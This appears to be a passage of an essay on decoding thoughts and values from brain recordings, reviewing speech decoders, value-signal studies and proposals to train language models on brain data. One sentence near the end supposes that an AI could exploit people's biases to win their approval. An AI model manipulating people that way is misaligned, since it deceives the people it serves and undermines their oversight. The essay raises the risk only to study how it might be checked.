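Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. When one participant had to remember three arrows before moving a joystick, a speech area held information about their directions. It held no detectable information when she saw a single arrow, or when she had to copy a line drawing with similar hand movements. She was probably repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers the decoder produced rose as they counted. The language model for this test treated each number separately, so it did not favour rising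 sequences.

Free thought was much harder to decode, and the researchers say they could not accurately recover complete, intelligible sentences from it. They asked participants to think about a favourite food or a film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words for the verbal prompts than when participants were told to clear their minds, but most of its sentences were "gibberish" with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers withheld the sentences because they couldn't tell how well the output matched participants' thoughts.

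The researchers also built two ways to keep inner speech private. The first keeps the device locked until the user imagines a keyword, and it correctly judged whether the user had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time. The second trains the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. Both protect a user from accidental disclosure, but not from someone who controls the device and removes the safeguard.

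### Stories and films from fMRI

In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues published the best-known decoder that needs no surgery. It reconstructs running text from fMRI scans. A language model generates possible continuations of the text, a second model predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the program keeps those whose predicted activity best matches the scan. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre pointed out that only three people took part and that each had listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner.

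The output is closer to a loose retelling than a transcript. In one passage, a narrator who didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away tells someone to leave her alone. In the decoded version, the narrator screams and cries, and somebody else says the line. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, an article in The Decoder, gives a word error rate of 92 to 94% for an earlier fMRI study, apparently this one. That figure understates the decoder's performance, since a good paraphrase can get nearly every word wrong. But the mistake about who said "leave me alone" matters if the aim is to find out what a person wants.

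Participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. The decoder could also describe events in silent films, though it had been trained on spoken stories.

Physics World reports that participants stopped the decoder from recovering the story they were hearing by naming animals in their heads or silently telling themselves another story. The decoder also produced unintelligible text when used on people it hadn't been trained on, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds*. Tang warned that better technology could change both results.

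Tomoyasu Horikawa's 2025 decoder writes captions for videos that people watch or later recall. According to PsyPost, one language model turns captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the decoder learns to predict those numbers from brain activity. Given new brain activity, a second language model guesses words and replaces them one at a time, bringing the sentence gradually closer to the decoded meaning. Horikawa compared the results with captions that people had written. Recall is closer to private thought than viewing is, since nothing on a screen drives the brain activity. But the experimenters know which videos the person has seen and can check the caption against them, which they couldn't do for a daydream.

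### One decoder taken apart

Brain2Qwerty v2, from Meta, is the most accurate recent system for decoding sentences without surgery. It uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which sensors around the head pick up the weak magnetic fields of active neurons. Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). Participants heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text. The system's average word error rate was 39%.

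*Text Without Typing* describes three stages. An encoder turns the MEG signal into characters. An "aligner" groups these into words and represents each word's meaning. Finally, a language model, Qwen3, uses both to write the sentence. The Decoder gives error rates for the encoder on its own, for the encoder with the simpler language model of version 1, which corrects strings of letters by how common they are, and for the full system:

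| | Word errors | Character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| With letter statistics | 43% | 26% |
| With Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

Word accuracy (100% minus the error rate) is 45% for the encoder alone and 61% for the full system, so the encoder reaches about three-quarters of the final accuracy without either language model. Even this may overstate what the brain signal contributes, because an encoder trained on English sentences can learn spelling patterns, such as *u* following *q*.

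Qwen3 lowers the word errors but raises the character errors. It writes fluent sentences even when the signal doesn't support them. For the participant with the worst results, the system decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader would have no reason to doubt that sentence, whereas errors in the encoder's raw output tend to be easy to recognize.

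Relying on a language model can make a decoder misreport a person's values. Suppose a dieter types "I would rather be fat", and the brain signal favours "fat" over "fit" by 4 to 1. If the language model rates "fit" as twenty times as likely as "fat" in such a sentence, the combined odds favour "fit" by 5 to 1, and the decoder outputs what dieters usually say. This error would be most common for people with unusual values, whose readings would be the most informative.

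The brain signals come mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, so the system decodes typing movements more than meaning. The participants also didn't compose the sentences they typed. Decoding speech that people only hear seems harder. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists a 2026 system, also using ten hours of MEG per person, that got 65.8% of characters wrong. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says Brain2Qwerty v2 can decode in real time, but The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says it can't.

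### A decoder that barely needed a brain

Replacing the brain recording with noise tests more directly how much of a decoder's success comes from the brain. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested an influential method on 723 people reading or listening to words. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) applied the noise test to that method in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*.

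The method takes the three seconds of recording from the start of each word and gives all the segments from a sentence to a neural network together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring segments overlap. The network can line up the overlapping parts and work out how long each word lasted. Since "the" is short and "yesterday" is long, the duration narrows down which word it was without using any information about brain activity.

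Jayalath and Parker Jones trained the decoder on one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech, and measured balanced accuracy for the 50 most frequent words. It reached 22.3% with real MEG and 22.0% with synthetic signals that contained no brain activity but overlapped in the same way. A version that received only the time between words reached 22.9%. When the network saw each piece of real MEG separately, accuracy fell to 9.5%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing among 50 words. They found the same effect in 32 more people.

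The fix was to keep decoding each word separately, which made the brain data more useful. Averaging several responses to the same word and adding a language model now helped a great deal. On 100 sentences of the kind a patient might need, with a vocabulary of 92 words, the word error rate fell from 65.6% with one response per word to 36.6% with five. The decoder was also given the number of words and when each one began, which nobody would know about a stranger's thoughts.

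Brain2Qwerty v2 doesn't receive keystroke times, so this particular shortcut shouldn't affect it. But the 2025 method had passed the usual tests on separate data, and other researchers had built on it, so good accuracy on new recordings evidently isn't enough to show that a decoder is reading the brain.

### From one person to another

Tang's decoder needed many hours with each person partly because brains differ in their fine detail, even after software has lined up their anatomy. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* describes the usual remedy, called functional alignment. Two people, *A* and *B*, look at the same pictures, and a program learns a conversion *W* that turns *B*'s activity into an estimate of *A*'s:

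activity of *A* ≈ *W* × activity of *B*

A decoder trained on *A*'s brain activity can then decode *B*'s converted activity. In *Through their eyes*, researchers used 952 shared images to align several people's brain activity to one participant's, then used that participant's decoder to reconstruct different images that the other people had seen.

The shared material does not have to involve language. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* mentions earlier work in which researchers trained decoders on people listening to stories, then transferred them to other people by comparing responses to silent films. This weakens the protection that seemed to exist in 2023, since someone might agree to watch a film without agreeing to have their thoughts decoded. They would still have to lie motionless and watch it, and could presumably disrupt later decoding by silently naming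 animals.

Pooling data from several people also helps. In one comparison in *Text Without Typing*, training Brain2Qwerty v2 on data from all nine people, instead of each person's data alone, cut the median person's word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%. But *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) calls differences between people a major challenge and says it remains unclear how to train decoders that account for them.

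### Why a fixed list is so much easier

Caltech's *Brain-Machine Interface Device Predicts Internal Speech in Second Patient* describes a device that needed about 15 minutes of training to recognise eight words that two paralysed people said silently. Choosing among eight equally likely words takes 3 bits of information, choosing among 125,000 takes about 17, and a ten-word sentence with no constraints would take about 170. Grammar and context reduce that a lot, but a language model then has to supply the missing information, and a private thought may not be the one that context makes likely.

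A fixed list of answers also hides failures. A decoder trained on adding and subtracting will output one or the other even when the person is thinking about food, unless its designers add a "none of these" option. With five stories, the researchers know the true answer is one of the five. Nobody has a complete list of what another person might be thinking, so any list might leave out the dieter's view of the weight-loss drug.

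A cooperative volunteer gives researchers extra information by thinking the right kind of thought at the right moment, holding it steady, and repeating it on request. But an ordinary thought may be half in words and half in pictures, and last a second. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may work only for definite mental strategies such as counting or rehearsing words, and that private inner monologue may be difficult or impossible to decode from motor cortex.

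### Whether more data would close the gap

Optimists can point out that the information is clearly in the brain, at least for some tasks. The Decoder reports word error rates below 2% for typing with implants, and Zhang and colleagues found that their decoder improved steadily each time the amount of data was multiplied. *Text Without Typing* puts the encoder's character error rate at roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings and 25% with 90, with no plateau. Some of the remaining error may come from poor analysis. In *MEG2text*, a company report, Yang and Duan (2026) raised the share of words that appeared among a decoder's top ten candidates by 16.92 percentage points, to 64.12%. Part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing words from the same neural features.

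These results suggest a way to decode private thoughts. Researchers could train a decoder on speech that people attempt or hear, for which labels are plentiful, and then apply it to inner speech, which the brain encodes similarly. They could also pool data from thousands of people and use a film to align each new person's brain activity with the pooled data. No experiment so far rules this out for thoughts that take the form of words.

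This trend must flatten at some point, though nobody knows where. If errors fell by another 25 points with the next 4.5-fold increase in data, they would reach zero at about 400 hours. A decoder trained on more typed sentences would also learn mostly about typing, which may not carry over to thoughts without words or movements.

An experiment could test the optimists' claim directly. A volunteer whose only preparation was watching a few films for alignment would wear a recorder while thinking freely. At 200 random moments a tone would sound, and the volunteer would write down the thought of the previous few seconds before seeing any decoded text. Judges would then try to match each decoded text to the right report out of ten by the same volunteer, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. If the other nine reports came from other people, a language model could do well by learning that this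 volunteer often thinks about food.

The researchers would also run the decoder on noise and on recordings from the wrong moments. If it matched 50% of the real recordings correctly but only about 10% of the others, it would be reading free thoughts, at least as the volunteer describes them. To test intentions, the volunteer could seal plans for the evening in an envelope, and the decoder would have to produce them without a list of options. A dieter's plan to skip dinner would be a good test, since the researchers could open the envelope and see whether the dieter ate.

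## What brain measurements reveal of values, and whether an AI could learn from them

Decoding the dieter's plan to skip dinner wouldn't reveal how much the dieter cares about losing weight. Neuroscientists study a narrower version of that question by looking for value signals, meaning brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person wants something, as measured by their choices, ratings or bids.

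Many of these signals come from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, and from the ventral striatum, much deeper in the brain. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) surveys this research. In some of the studies, activity in the prefrontal area tracked the value of very different kinds of goods, which suggests that the brain compares them on a common scale. The activity also varied with how much self-control people were exerting. Activity in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex depended on the person's current state, such as hunger.

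A value signal is much less than a value in the full sense. It is a response to something a person is seeing or considering, so the dieter's brain has no signal for the weight-loss drug until somebody mentions it. The signal also shows roughly how much the dieter wants something, but not why. If the brain has a common currency, an observer might compare the dieter's responses to the thought of being slim and to a good meal. But if irrelevant numbers can shift the price people put on a bottle of wine, they may also shift the brain's response to the wine.

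### Predicting choices that people don't expect

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) tested whether brain activity can predict choices that people don't yet know they will have to make. Thirty-five people ate nothing for four hours, then looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, in an fMRI scanner. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end. After the scan, the researchers surprised them by asking them to choose between two snacks 50 times, and told them that one of these choices would count. Each snack appeared in only one pair.

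For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 48 of the pairs and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a snack from its training data.

Eight people moved their heads too much, which left 27. For just over half of them, the model beat guessing and got 68.2% of the choices right. For the others, it was right less than 60% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. For a two-way choice, 68.2% accuracy works out to about a tenth of a bit of information.

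The 68.2% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it leaves out everyone for whom the method failed. With 50 choices per person, luck typically moves a score by about seven percentage points in either direction, so some of the difference between the two groups may be luck. If the unsuccessful models averaged 55%, the average for all 27 people would be about 62%.

Smith and colleagues were more interested in whether the model's probabilities were right. A model is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that gives every snack a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting choices. For the successful half, the model's probabilities were informative even though its predictions were often wrong. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by 10 points, the actual frequency rose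 by about 8.

A model of the whole group's average response predicted how much the group liked new snacks more accurately than the successful individual models predicted single choices, even though the average included the people for whom individual prediction had failed. A model fitted to one group also worked moderately well on another. That would help a company predict which snack would sell, but averaging removes whatever makes one person's values unusual.

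The researchers hoped eventually to predict choices that nobody can observe, such as what people would pay to keep a coastline pristine. Critics objected that nobody could ever check such predictions. Smith and colleagues replied that economists extrapolate all the time, and that a method that has worked across a wide enough range of cases deserves some trust outside that range. This reply is reasonable, and it would also apply to predicting the dieter's view of the drug. But the experiment only extrapolated from some snacks to other snacks, and extrapolating to the drug would be a much bigger step.

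They also did not test whether the brain scans predicted choices any better than asking people how much they liked each snack.

### Using a scanner to make people honest

Asking people how much they value something works badly when an honest answer costs them money. Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a security guard, and each will pay in proportion to how much they say the guard is worth to them. Everyone has a reason to understate that amount, so the residents may not hire a guard even if the benefits exceed the cost. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

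They have also proved that no rules based only on what people report can do all of the following: buy the good exactly when it is worth the cost, make honesty everyone's best policy, raise the whole cost from the group, and ensure that nobody expects to lose by taking part. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) avoided this limit by adding brain measurements to the reports.

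Ten people played 50 rounds each in an fMRI scanner. In each round, a screen showed the player how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). The payoff for the round included that amount if the group bought the good. A decoder predicted from the brain's response to the screen whether the amount was high or low. The player then reported "high" or "low", and paid a higher tax if the report didn't match the decoder's prediction.

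A simplified version shows why even a poor decoder can be enough. Suppose a lie saves the player *G* dollars, a mismatch costs *P* dollars, and the decoder is right with probability *a*. An honest player pays the penalty with probability 1 − *a*, and a liar pays it with probability *a*. Lying therefore adds

*aP* − (1 − *a*)*P* = (2*a* − 1)*P*

to the expected tax, and honesty pays if this is more than *G*. With a decoder that is right 60% of the time, the penalty has to be more than five times what the lie would save. But honest players would also pay that penalty in 40% of rounds, which is why a weak decoder makes it hard to ensure that everyone gains by taking part, especially people who hate risk.

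Players truthfully reported 99.5% of the high values and 96.5% of the low ones. The group achieved 93% of the benefit that a planner who knew everyone's values could have, while the best rules without brain data would in theory have achieved 23%.

But the decoder was right just 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which puts it one and a half standard errors above chance. Accuracy of 56% provides about a hundredth of a bit of information per round. The researchers had told the players that the decoder was right 60% of the time, a figure from an earlier run with 14 other people, and players guessed that it would reach 64% on their own brains. They got no feedback during the game, so they couldn't learn its actual accuracy. The players were honest because they believed in the brain readings, even though the readings revealed very little. As Krajbich and colleagues point out,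 any informative signal could replace fMRI, possibly even pupil size.

The values also weren't the players' own, since each player had just read the amount on a screen. In Caltech's announcement of the study, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined a more ambitious use. A government could decide whether a new highway was worth building by scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit, instead of holding a vote. But nobody could assign people their values for a real highway in advance, so the decoder's designers would have no certain answers to train it on.

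### Inferring a mental state from an active region

Both research teams trained their models on answers they already had. Without this step, a researcher could use what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which here means concluding that a person values what they are looking at because a region that earlier studies have linked to value is active. This often fails because most regions respond to several things. According to Donoso's survey, activity in the ventral striatum is associated with expected reward, but also with effort, novelty and the discovery that a new rule works. If this region became active when the dieter first read about the drug, the dieter might be attracted to the drug or might just find it new.

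Bayes' theorem shows how large the error can be. Suppose a region is active for 80% of the things a person wants and 40% of the things they don't, and that they want 30% of what they see. If the region is active, the probability that they want the thing in front of them is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

The region responds to most of what the person wants, but when it is active, the person probably doesn't want what they are looking at. Activity in a more selective region would be better evidence, and researchers can use earlier studies to estimate how selective a region is.

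Researchers may also measure the wrong kind of value. Sotala cites evidence that the brain has distinct processes for wanting and liking, and that experimenters can suppress one without affecting the other. Rats normally dislike and avoid very salty food. When experimenters deprived them of salt, the rats began to want the food before tasting it again and discovering that they now liked it. Similarly, the dieter might crave cake far more than they enjoy it.

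Sotala's account of values focuses on liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion than to a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, but it is also a normative assumption, so no brain scan could confirm it.

### How much of the brain would anyone have to read?

In the LessWrong post *Neuroscience and Alignment*, a machine-learning researcher argues that people who want to align AI should decode human values "directly from the source". The researcher hopes the brain contains clean values, or a mechanism that generates them, that people could understand without understanding the rest of the brain. If it doesn't, every computation in the brain is necessary for human morality, so an AI trained on human ratings would be missing something essential, and only a whole-brain emulation would share human values.

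This conclusion seems too strong. People predict what their friends care about without simulating any neurons, so an AI might learn values reasonably well without reproducing the mechanism behind them. A commenter also pointed out that the hope combines two ideas. Values might be represented so cleanly that someone could spot them by studying the brain, or they might be separable from everything else only after someone decides what counts as a value.

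An essay in Asterisk describes a seemingly compact mechanism proposed by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of fixed, evolved rules. Its rewards and other training signals determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue.

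Byrnes must also explain how fixed rules can make people care about things that didn't exist when those rules evolved. For example, someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the steering subsystem contains no concept of a scientist. He suggests that circuits called Thought Assessors, probably mostly in and around the striatum, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each one starts with many inputs from the learning subsystem and keeps those that improve its predictions. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, including one that estimates how rewarding a thought is overall and others that predict goosebumps or tears.

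Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which hint at danger but are basically safe. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this response can later link it to much more abstract threats, such as social awkwardness, so adults laugh at jokes.

Some evidence supports parts of this theory. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many special-purpose rules there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. But this evidence doesn't show that Thought Assessors work as Byrnes describes, and he hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

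If Byrnes is right, the steering subsystem is a compact origin of values. Reading it would still reveal little about what one person values, because most of its rules are common to the species and none concerns dieting. The dieter's wish would depend on learned connections between those rules and concepts in the cortex, and an interpreter would have to read both ends of each connection. Byrnes instead wants to learn how the brain produces kindness so that engineers can design training signals that produce something similar in a brain-like AI.

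A commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* doubted that copying the brain's moral machinery into an AI would be safe. The commenter argued that a person's surroundings and brain size shape their moral reasoning, as a hole shapes a puddle, and that this reasoning might change in a brain hundreds of times larger. The post's author replied that people would probably still care about not killing their families, and that finding out which conditions matter is a technical problem.

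Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, instead thinks that human values are mainly concepts that people learn from their culture, largely through language. In his account, the cortex stores these concepts in a web of associations. The brain's reward system attaches good or bad feelings to them, and the feelings spread to related concepts. For example, someone who keeps hearing "slim" together with "disciplined" may come to admire slimness because they admire discipline. He thinks innate drives matter most when people are hungry or in danger, and much less when their basic needs are met. Millidge says his account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in places.

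If his account is roughly right, reading values from the brain would require much of the cortex's model of the world, which is far from a compact source. But an interpreter might not need to extract that model from a scan, because people who share a culture share many concepts, and an AI can learn those from text. A scan of the dieter would then be useful mainly for finding which feelings are attached to the concepts, and how strongly.

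Sotala's proposal is similar, but he explains how an AI might use it. In his account, a value is a concept that has become associated with reward and now carries a good or bad feeling, which psychologists call affect. An AI would first find out what a person experiences as rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome such as the drug, it would estimate how much reward the dieter would get from living that way, and use this to predict how the dieter would come to feel about it.

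Sotala admits that the proposal isn't yet specific enough to test and that he hadn't considered the neuroscience in depth. The proposal also doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as the dieter does at the party.

The snack experiment provides a little evidence about where the useful information is. Smith and colleagues used data from the entire brain, and their success rates were slightly higher than those of an earlier study that used only the known value regions, even though their task was probably harder. The two studies also used different statistical methods, so the difference may not come from the choice of regions. A better comparison would apply the same method to the same recordings, leaving out different regions to measure how much accuracy falls.

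### Training AI on brain data

Donoso cites several studies in which robots learned from reward or error signals in EEG recordings. When a person sees a robot arm move the wrong way, the brain's response to the mistake can serve as a penalty, so nobody has to press a button. Other researchers have used fMRI data to make programs somewhat better at recognising objects. Machines can therefore learn from brain data, but recognising a wrong movement is far simpler than knowing what someone values.

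A 2026 study that Donoso cites comes closer, using EEG signals to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. A preference for one picture over another is real but narrow.

A small team of AI safety researchers tried to use brain data to improve a language model's moral judgment. They used fMRI recordings, made at MIT more than a decade earlier, of people reading short stories about right and wrong actions and rating each action from 1 to 4. The team added an output to each of four fairly small language models and trained the models to predict the activity of 1,024 brain regions from the text of a story. They hoped this would improve the models' scores on ETHICS, a set of test questions about whether people would judge everyday actions acceptable.

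After about 450 training runs, the team found no consistent improvement over training on ETHICS alone. One model gained about 1 percentage point on the harder questions and 2.5 on the ordinary ones, but both gains were within the margin of error. The models' internal activity also didn't become more similar to the brain recordings, so the models may not have learned much from them. As the team noted, the failure is therefore weak evidence that such data can't help. The team had also hoped to find out whether a model would learn more from the recordings than from the participants' ratings from 1 to 4, but they never ran an experiment with the ratings.

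Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, proposes adding brain data to the training of large language models on a much bigger scale. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that would score well. In his version, the raters would also wear EEG caps or lie in scanners. The language model would learn to maximise

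E[*r*(*x*, *y*) + *αB*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))]

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer, and *r* is the predicted rating. *B* is a value signal from the rater's brain, or a prediction of that signal for answers that no rater has seen. The last term penalises the model, π, for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, π₀. *α* and *β* set the weights of the brain signal and the penalty.

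Suppose the dieter is a rater and asks for a dessert. One answer suggests a bowl of berries, which the dieter rates at 2.0 while the value signal is 0.1. Another suggests chocolate cake, with a rating of 1.8 and a signal of 0.9. If the penalty is the same for both, berries win when

2.0 + 0.1*α* > 1.8 + 0.9*α*

which means when *α* is below 0.25. Above that, the model learns to recommend cake. The brain data don't determine *α*, so the developers would be deciding how much a craving counts against a considered answer, perhaps without noticing. Donoso also suggests less risky uses, such as giving more weight to ratings when the rater's brain shows signs of confidence.

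Donoso's paper makes a proposal but reports no experiment. It mainly argues that all voluntary behaviour originates in the brain, so brain activity contains everything that behaviour reveals and more. That may be true of brain activity, but recordings of it miss some of what behaviour reveals. The best recent decoder of typing from recordings made outside the skull got 39% of words wrong, whereas a keyboard records every letter. Donoso accepts that recordings are only an approximation. He also repeats a sensible rule from other researchers, that brain data are worth collecting only if they are cheaper than behavioural data or contain something behaviour can't reveal. They are clearly not cheaper at present.

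### Can a decoder be more honest than the people it learned from?

The best argument for brain data is that what people say about their values is often distorted. When researchers ask hypothetical questions, people tend to overstate how much they would pay and to favour whatever seems more virtuous. They may also be unaware of some of the automatic processes that influence their choices. A dieter's brain responds to a picture of cake whether or not the dieter wants to admit it. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, while people in a scanner judged the age of paintings, faces and houses, activity in the brain's value regions tracked how much they liked each item.

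On the other hand, a decoder may inherit the same distortion from its labels. Suppose the labels are people's own ratings, and each rating is *v* + *e*, where *v* is how much the person really values the thing and *e* is the error in the report. Given enough data, a decoder that predicts ratings from brain activity *b* will output

E[*v* | *b*] + E[*e* | *b*]

If the errors are random slips, the second term is zero, and the decoder can be more accurate than any single rating it learned from. But suppose the dieter rates all healthy food two points too high. The recordings show which foods the dieter's brain recognises as healthy, so the decoder learns to add two points to those foods. Brain data can therefore remove noise from people's reports, but they won't automatically remove a consistent bias. Using real choices as labels avoids the inflated ratings, but the dieter may choose cake despite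 wanting to eat healthily.

Researchers could collect the labels when people have no reason to lie, then use the decoder when they do. Krajbich and colleagues did something like this with the 14 people in their earlier run, who didn't know that anyone was predicting their values and whose payoffs didn't depend on the predictions. The method works only if the brain responds the same way in both settings, and the failure of the intention decoder in a new context suggests that it may not. The method also can't correct self-deception, because a dieter who believes their own flattering account will give the same answers in private.

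Another argument for brain data is that it could help people check an AI that already claims to understand human values. *Neuroscience and Alignment* warns that such an AI could exploit people's biases to win their approval, and favors testing its claims by studying the brain directly. Flattery would indeed distort a brain recording less easily than a person's judgment. But people would need help to interpret the recordings, quite possibly from the AI they were trying to check.

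Language models learn much about human values without any brain data. Novels, advice columns and arguments describe what people care about and how they lie about it. A model trained on thousands of accounts of dieting has probably learned that dieters understate how much they eat, and can allow for it. Millidge thinks text may even be a better guide than the brain's reward system, because people write about the values they endorse, while their innate drives often conflict with those values.

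General text can show a model how people typically feel about food and weight, but not what trade-off this dieter would accept. The dieter's own messages and a long conversation would help, and both cost much less than a scan. Brain data would be most useful for learning what those didn't reveal. Neither text nor brain data would solve the separate problem of getting an AI to act on the values it had learned.

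### A test of what brain data add

To find out whether brain data add anything to a prediction, researchers would first have to give the predictor the other available evidence. They could recruit a few hundred people about to start a diet and give a language model each person's past choices, ratings and answers from an hour-long interview. One version of the model would get nothing more. A second would also get an hour of brain recordings made while the person considered possible meals and outcomes. A third would get someone else's recordings, to check that any gain came from this person's brain. A fourth would get a second hour of interview instead, to check whether brain recordings add more than an interview of the same length.

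Each version would predict what people chose over the next three months and what they said about those choices at the end, after living with the results. The researchers could word the final questions in several ways and count a prediction as a success only if the person's answer stayed the same across wordings.

The experiment would have to be fairly large, because the gain might be small. Suppose two versions disagree on 10 of every 100 choices, and the one with brain data is right on 6 of those 10 and the other on 4. Brain data would then raise accuracy by 2 percentage points. The standard error of that gain over *n* independent choices is about √(0.1/*n*), so the gain would be twice its standard error with about 1,000 choices. Smith and colleagues recorded 1,350 choices from their 27 usable participants, but choices by the same person aren't independent, so a convincing test would need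 more people.

Developers could run a similar test on Donoso's proposal. They would train one assistant on ratings alone, another on the same ratings plus the raters' brain signals, and a third on the ratings plus shuffled signals. Each person would use one assistant for a month without knowing which, then say whether its advice had been good for them.

If brain recordings predict what dieters say after three months better than the second interview does, they contain information about considered values that people can't or won't put into words. If the recordings improve only the predictions of what dieters eat, they would mostly reflect cravings, and an AI meant to help the dieter would learn more from the second interview.
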